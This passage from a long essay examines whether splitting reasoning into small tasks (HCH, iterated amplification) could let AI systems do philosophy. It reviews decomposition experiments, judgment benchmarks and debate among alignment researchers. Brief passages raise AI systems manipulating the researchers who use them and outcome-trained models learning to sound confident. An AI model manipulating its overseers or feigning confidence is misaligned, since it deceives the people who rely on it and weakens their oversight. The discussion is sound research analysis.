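These experiments somewhat support the idea that success depends on knowing the right division. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the division, and Zhang and colleagues got much better results when they gave the model hints. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, warns that a model that chooses its own division may skip necessary parts or add irrelevant ones. But in the experiments, the model sometimes did well on its own, especially when the task suggested an obvious division, such as going through a list line by line.

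The structure of a problem can also determine how to divide it. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a task as a set of constraints and divides them so that each part stays simple and the parts can still be true together. The method improved completion rates on a set of logical problems by up to 15 per cent. The four conflicting claims in the mere addition argument are constraints of this kind. But someone would first have to state them precisely, and much of the philosophical work is deciding what "better" or "not worse than" means.

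Splitting also helped when the material was too long or too noisy for one model call. This advantage matters less in philosophy, where the question is usually short but needs a great deal of thinking. The long problems that GPT-5.2 attempted are therefore a closer comparison than OOLONG.

The systems could run without the right answers. Meyerson's took a vote among model calls, and Zhang's let the model determine when it was finished. But the researchers needed the answers beforehand to choose the number of votes, and afterwards to discover that a way of dividing a problem had failed. Without an answer key, GPT-5.2's own way of dividing maths problems might have looked as sensible as the hints.

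Most of the models were small or at least a year old by autumn 2026. Stronger models may divide problems better, but they may also gain less from doing so. Tran and Kiela cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which, at equal computation, the benefits of using several calls shrank or reversed as the model improved.

### Definitions, dilemmas and objections

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which one person proposes a definition, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it with 20 concepts, including friend, game and expert, using a separate call for each step. In half of the chains, each call saw only the current definition, while in the rest it also saw every earlier counterexample and repair. The chains without memory are like a relay of copies of Hugh who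 pass on only their latest result.

The first rounds often went well. One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun". A model call then produced a counterexample: a professional poker player who is under stress and isn't enjoying himself, but is still playing a game. All five human judges (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted the counterexample, as did Claude Opus 4.5, which judged most of the results.

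In chains of 50 rounds with three companies' models, the rated accuracy of the definitions rose for about two rounds and then stayed level. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, mostly because the models kept adding special cases. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Since accuracy had stopped improving, better definitions probably don't explain much of this decline.

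When Opus played chains of ten rounds alone, it judged 36 per cent of its own counterexamples valid, so on average more than six of the ten repairs responded to an invalid counterexample. The true number may be higher, because in a sample of 60 counterexamples from early rounds, Opus accepted 60 per cent while the human judges accepted an average of 32 per cent.

Seeing the history made almost no difference. In Opus's chains, 35.0 per cent of the counterexamples were valid with it and 36.0 per cent without it. This is mildly encouraging for HCH, since the calls don't seem to have done worse in isolation. But they may have been too poor at finding counterexamples for extra information to help. The experiment compares chains with and without memory, so it doesn't show whether a single call that worked on a definition for just as long would have done better.

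Some definitions also alternated between versions. The requirement that an expert understand principles as well as know facts appeared or disappeared about four times per chain over Opus's ten rounds. Stopping after a fixed number of rounds would give whichever version came last, as it would in an HCH tree whose answer alternates with depth.

Drucker and Mahowald point out that human philosophers do improve their definitions over long periods, but that nobody knows how well they would do in such a short time.

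Their results also cast doubt on whether people can reliably check a single philosophical step. Pairs of human judges agreed on whether a counterexample was valid in only 57 to 78 per cent of cases. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.10 and 0.38. The judges disagreed, for example, about whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child of something. The stopped clock is an unusually clear counterexample.

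Voting among copies of Opus would not remove such disagreements, because the copies would probably all be lenient about counterexamples in the same way. Of the 108 cases in which a person and Opus disagreed about a counterexample, Opus accepted it in 96. For example, one call produced the objection that children's make-believe without rules is a game, so a definition that excludes it must be wrong. Four of the five people rejected this, while Opus accepted it and appealed to developmental psychologists.

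Researchers have also split up moral questions. *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (Bang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that looks for ethical principles relevant to a dilemma and then writes an answer based on them. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) divided the reasoning into five sections but kept them in one model call. The model names a protagonist, lists the people affected, predicts consequences two steps ahead, states what is uncertain and only then decides. On 100 everyday dilemmas, the share of replies that mentioned at most one affected person fell from as much as 31 per cent to below 1 per cent.

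In another version, three model calls argued on behalf of different people affected by a decision and then voted on a compromise. They agreed fully in 95 per cent of one set of cases. These figures show that the replies covered more considerations and that the calls could agree, but they don't measure whether the decisions were right.

Researchers can also divide the judgment of an argument into separate questions while letting the judge see the whole argument. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 objections to philosophical and other positions. For each objection, raters judged separately how central the attacked point was, how successful the attack was, and whether the objection was correct and clear. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues think people can judge arguments more easily than conclusions, and more easily still when they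 know the surrounding debate, so their approach is nearly the opposite of showing each judge one isolated step.

In one example, somebody claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so he ought to marry Madeline. An objector replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection full marks for centrality and almost none for strength, because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim. Claude Opus 4 gave the objection 0.9 out of 1 for strength. It had gone through the separate ratings one by one, but still didn't distinguish having a moral belief from reporting one.

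Cooper and colleagues found that ratings of centrality and strength can trade off, depending on how a rater understands the objection, so they advise using only the product of the two. Researchers could use their collection to test whether models judge philosophical arguments better in pieces or as a whole. The score would measure how well the models agree with a handful of people, one of whom, Emery Cooper, gave 946 of the 1,458 ratings.

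## How the approach fared in practice and how AI systems do philosophy now

Ought seems to have published nothing more about experiments with people after its January 2020 study of film reviews. Evans announced the results and called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps. Dai asked under the announcement what the end of Ought's updates implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition, but nobody answered.

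### From volunteers to language models

Ought continued to divide up reasoning, but gave the parts to language models. In September 2022, it invited people to a "lab meeting" on its progress in using models to split reasoning tasks into subtasks that are easier to do and evaluate.

This was part of Ought's work on process-based systems, whose steps developers supervise directly, unlike outcome-based systems, which they judge only by the final results. Ought argued that supervising the process was better for reasoning in the short run and better for alignment. It was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, on this principle.

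Suppose a doctor asks such an assistant whether a drug improves memory. Developers of an outcome-based system might train it on which answers doctors like, and it could learn to sound confident. In a process-based system, one step might find the trials, a second record the number of participants in each, and a third look for faults in their design. If the second step records 200 participants for a trial that had 20, a developer can check the paper, find the mistake and correct that step.

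The developer can do this because a step in a literature review is based on a paper. Few steps in philosophy are, so even great success with research papers would be weak evidence that the method works in philosophy.

Ought gave reasons for supervising steps but apparently none for ending the human trials, so treating the change as a refutation would be a mistake. The people in the trials had always stood in for machines, so once language models could answer short questions, there was less reason to have people spend two months on a single unfinished tree.

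Christiano also changed direction. He said in *AMA* (2021), a public question-and-answer session, that he had left OpenAI largely to do more theoretical work. He would probably have left sooner, but he was managing the alignment team after the departure of Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate with him. Neither his reason for leaving nor his reason for staying longer had to do with amplification failing. He put the chance of developing an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should align powerful systems at about 50 per cent, and thought most people around him were far more doubtful.

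Christiano chose the importance of "epistemic competitiveness" as his favourite when asked for important ideas that nobody had written up properly. This seems to continue his work on universality, since both concern whether overseers can know what their systems know. He also thought it was an open question how "alien" the knowledge of machine-learning systems would be. If it is very alien, a tree of people may be unable to put it into words, which was the worry about Ramanujan.

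### Long reasoning in a single context

Ought wanted short tasks partly because hours of silent thought leave no record for a model to learn from. Developers have since trained models to reason at length by using maths and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. In Ought's terms, this is closer to outcome-based training, and philosophy has no such answers to train on.

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, lists results for two Claude models from 2025 that could use up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, or about 24,000 words at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Ought's judges of album reviews could read 650 characters, or about 110 words. A model with that much room can return to a doubt raised early in its reasoning without anyone having to write it down for someone who hasn't seen the earlier work.

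A result from September 2026 suggests how much an AI system's performance can depend on keeping its earlier thoughts. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that people can solve but that AI systems found almost impossible when it came out in March. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up. The trade publication R&D World reports that it scored 99.9 per cent with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. This difference fits Dai's concern about a philosopher's hidden state, though the adapter may have helped in other ways. The result also may not carry over to philosophy, because a game shows the player when a move has worked.

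Decomposition is therefore less necessary for producing long reasoning than it seemed in 2018, but it may still help people check that reasoning. At 240 words a minute, one person would need 100 minutes to read 24,000 words. A hundred people could split the text and finish in a minute, but like Ought's judges, each would see only one piece.

Reading a model's reasoning can expose a mistake. When Claude Opus 4 overrated the objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, it wrote that the first premise "smuggles in normative content". A reader who sees that the premise only reports a belief can tell where the model went wrong. People outside the company can't check reasoning that the company keeps hidden, and even visible reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A tree at least requires its nodes to write something down at every handover, though each node may still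 leave out its real reasons.

### Tests of philosophical judgment

The most informative numbers on how well current models handle philosophical arguments come from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Their index covers questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof, so people have to rely on argument. It combines three tests:

- LMCA, an enlarged version of their collection of rated objections, now has 1,461 objections to 560 positions. A model rates the objections, and the score is the correlation between its overall ratings and those of the experts, multiplied by 100.
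- ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions in decision theory, about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with near copies of itself.

LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and the others 20 per cent each. Experts don't fully agree with each other, so the researchers estimate that even the best possible judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The highest realistic score on the index is then

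$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91.$$

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on LMCA, 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers expect the benchmark to start saturating in about a year. Two of the six researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.

Models have almost reached the maximum score on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly, but they remain well below the maximum on the other two tests. DTBench is closer to logic than the other tests are, since the experts who wrote and checked its questions could agree on a right answer. Models may be better at working out what follows from a theory than at judging how much an objection damages it.

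ACCoRD comes close to testing a tree. One copy of a model might give a 30 per cent chance that insects can suffer, while another gives a 40 per cent chance that they can suffer *and* that their suffering matters as much as ours. These estimates can't both be right, because the second claim includes the first. Demski worried that HCH had no guarantee against this kind of inconsistency, and ACCoRD measures how often it occurs. A perfect score wouldn't show that the answers were true, since a model can be consistently wrong.

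A model can also get a high LMCA score while rating objections far too generously. If experts give three objections 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and a model gives them 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the correlation is perfect even though every rating is 0.3 too high. Opus 4.5 was also too generous in the counterexample game. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the objections, so a model does well largely by agreeing with her.

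The way people produced the ratings is more encouraging for factored cognition. With short texts, Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes per objection, which would fit within the time limit in Ought's thought experiment. Their ratings were also close in at least one case, where four of them gave an objection to approval voting (an election system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like) overall marks between 0.27 and 0.35. The judges in the counterexample game agreed much less. A detailed rubric probably helped Cooper and colleagues agree, and working together and discussing disagreements may have helped too. These results suggest that judging an objection is a small enough task for a node, provided that the node is given the whole position under attack.

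Longer thinking did not clearly make models better judges in 2025. On the earlier version of the collection, Cooper and colleagues measured models' error in ranking objections to the same position, where a perfect ranking scored 0 and guessing scored 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080. Extra thinking improved Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers' best guess was that thinking trained on maths and code doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

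That doesn't mean models should answer without reasoning, since they were already writing out an analysis before each rating. In *ArgBench* (2026), which brings together 46 tests of skill with arguments, asking models to reason step by step worked best for judging an argument's quality, though this was still the hardest of the five skills tested. For the 2026 index, Cooper and colleagues ran every model at maximum effort, so the scores don't show whether newer models gain more from thinking longer.

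A 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts. The agents seemed exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily check their progress and try many approaches. In philosophy, they can try many approaches but have no easy way to check whether these are working.

Other tests make philosophy easier to mark by changing the question. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand views about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. A model can do this well without knowing which view is right. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to reason from a moral principle to a verdict and lay out the steps in between. Follow-up experiments raised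 the question of how much the scores reflected reasoning rather than the required format.

None of these studies reports a system that split a philosophical argument among separate model calls and combined their results. Even in LMCA, one call receives the whole argument and produces all the ratings. The scores therefore show what models have achieved without factored cognition, but not whether it would help.

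### What philosophers make of the results

*From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, describes studies in which GPT-3 produced texts comparable to those of professional philosophers, including Daniel Dennett. General readers found it particularly hard to recognise the machine's answers. The imitation is impressive, but readers might also mistake a false argument in Dennett's style for his own work.

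Ding (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. At first they resisted AI, then they accepted it as a tool, and by the end they questioned on principle whether it could think philosophically. Others are enthusiastic about the tool, including the podcast host Robert Wiblin and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who discussed in 2026 "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". Someone can find a model very useful for raising objections and still not trust its conclusions.

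The *AI Philosophy Competition* may soon provide a better comparison. It accepts essays written mainly by AI until 31 October 2026, and philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge them. Entrants must explain how they produced each essay, and $5,000 of the $11,000 in prizes is for creative methods. An essay produced by a tree of model calls could compete against one from a single long run. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), calls the judges good but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better.

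Some philosophers think it matters who wrote an essay even if the arguments look good. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have stronger evidence that a result is worth taking seriously when a respected colleague has struggled to find the right words for it than when the colleague merely approved a model's text. Hugh's role in the tree is somewhere between these. He combines the replies himself but can only assent to most of the reasoning behind them. After distillation, he no longer has a part in producing the final answer.

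### Whether general ability will be enough

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates. The blogger argues that evolution never selected people for true beliefs about free will or the nature of time, but general intelligence still allowed them to make progress on such questions, and it may do the same for AI. The blogger estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

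*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) discusses a view that would support this optimism. Williamson, a philosopher, thinks philosophy is a science, though like mathematics it isn't a natural one. If its methods are much like those of other sciences, a system that is good at science should have much of what it needs to do philosophy. But as Bentham's Bulldog admits, a system could reason carefully from bad starting points and end up with a consistent set of errors.

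The same essay suggests an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers first grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The ladder keeps the rounds of iterated amplification but drops the division into small tasks. It assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write.

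How much the systems can improve over repeated rounds depends on whether judges can keep recognising work better than their own. Suppose skill were a single number, and judges could recognise work up to 10 per cent better than their own. If that margin held, the systems would be about 2.6 times as good as the first judges after ten rounds. If it halved after each round, they would never be more than about 21 per cent better. In a podcast episode on these proposals, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubted that such self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

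Bentham's Bulldog prefers a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason by different rules, with some perhaps trusting intuitions more than others. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, then ask the best one about philosophy. This would provide the outside score that amplification lacks. But the rules that work best for forecasting may not work best for ethics, and using film reviews to choose settings for philosophical arguments has the same weakness.

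### Whether philosophy can wait

Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, also expects capability to come by default, at least eventually. He works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity. He worries more about disposition, or whether a system that can reason in ways people would endorse will actually do so. He sees much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, which AI systems will often have to do. For example, people know roughly what manipulation is between friends, but not what would count as manipulation by a system that argues far better than they do.

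Carlsmith says "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend such concepts, particularly in ethics. If so, this counts somewhat in favor of HCH, because the reasoning at every node is human by definition. A model that thinks alone for 24,000 words is not guaranteed to reason in a human-like way, however able it is. But different people would extend their concepts differently, so somebody still has to choose whose philosophy the system should follow.

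Carlsmith suggests first building AI systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and then using them to work out how to handle the more delicate questions. He thinks people don't need to solve philosophy's big questions now, or even settle how to solve them. Manipulation is an exception, because the systems that help with this research may already be able to manipulate the researchers.

Dai is less willing to leave these questions for later. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he asked why almost nobody else was trying to make sure that AI systems would be good at philosophy. He described four people he knew. One expected the first aligned system to quickly copy human minds into computers and leave philosophy to the copies, who could presumably reflect for years without dividing up the work. Another had an unpublished idea and was fairly sure it would work. A third kept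 the subject at the back of their mind, and the fourth thought it was important but was better suited to other work. Dai concluded that humanity was far from having the problem under control.

A commenter replied that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, and expected to learn more philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation. If so, the objection applies as much to one person thinking alone for ten years as to a tree of copies. Dai asked which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. The commenter answered that it had clarified their own values and practical decisions, but this doesn't obviously help answer the question of whether a copy of Hugh is Hugh.

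Dai's interview with Forethought also covered whether the wisdom of the most advanced systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, maths and science. The steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index doesn't resolve this question, because a point on the index isn't comparable to a point on a maths test.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay described how such a lag could become permanent. Once AI systems surpass people at most things, it may be too late to pause, unless the systems realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand why that matters. The commenter expected that, by default, they would lack this insight too. People could use tests like LMCA to discover the problem earlier, but only while they can still tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones themselves.
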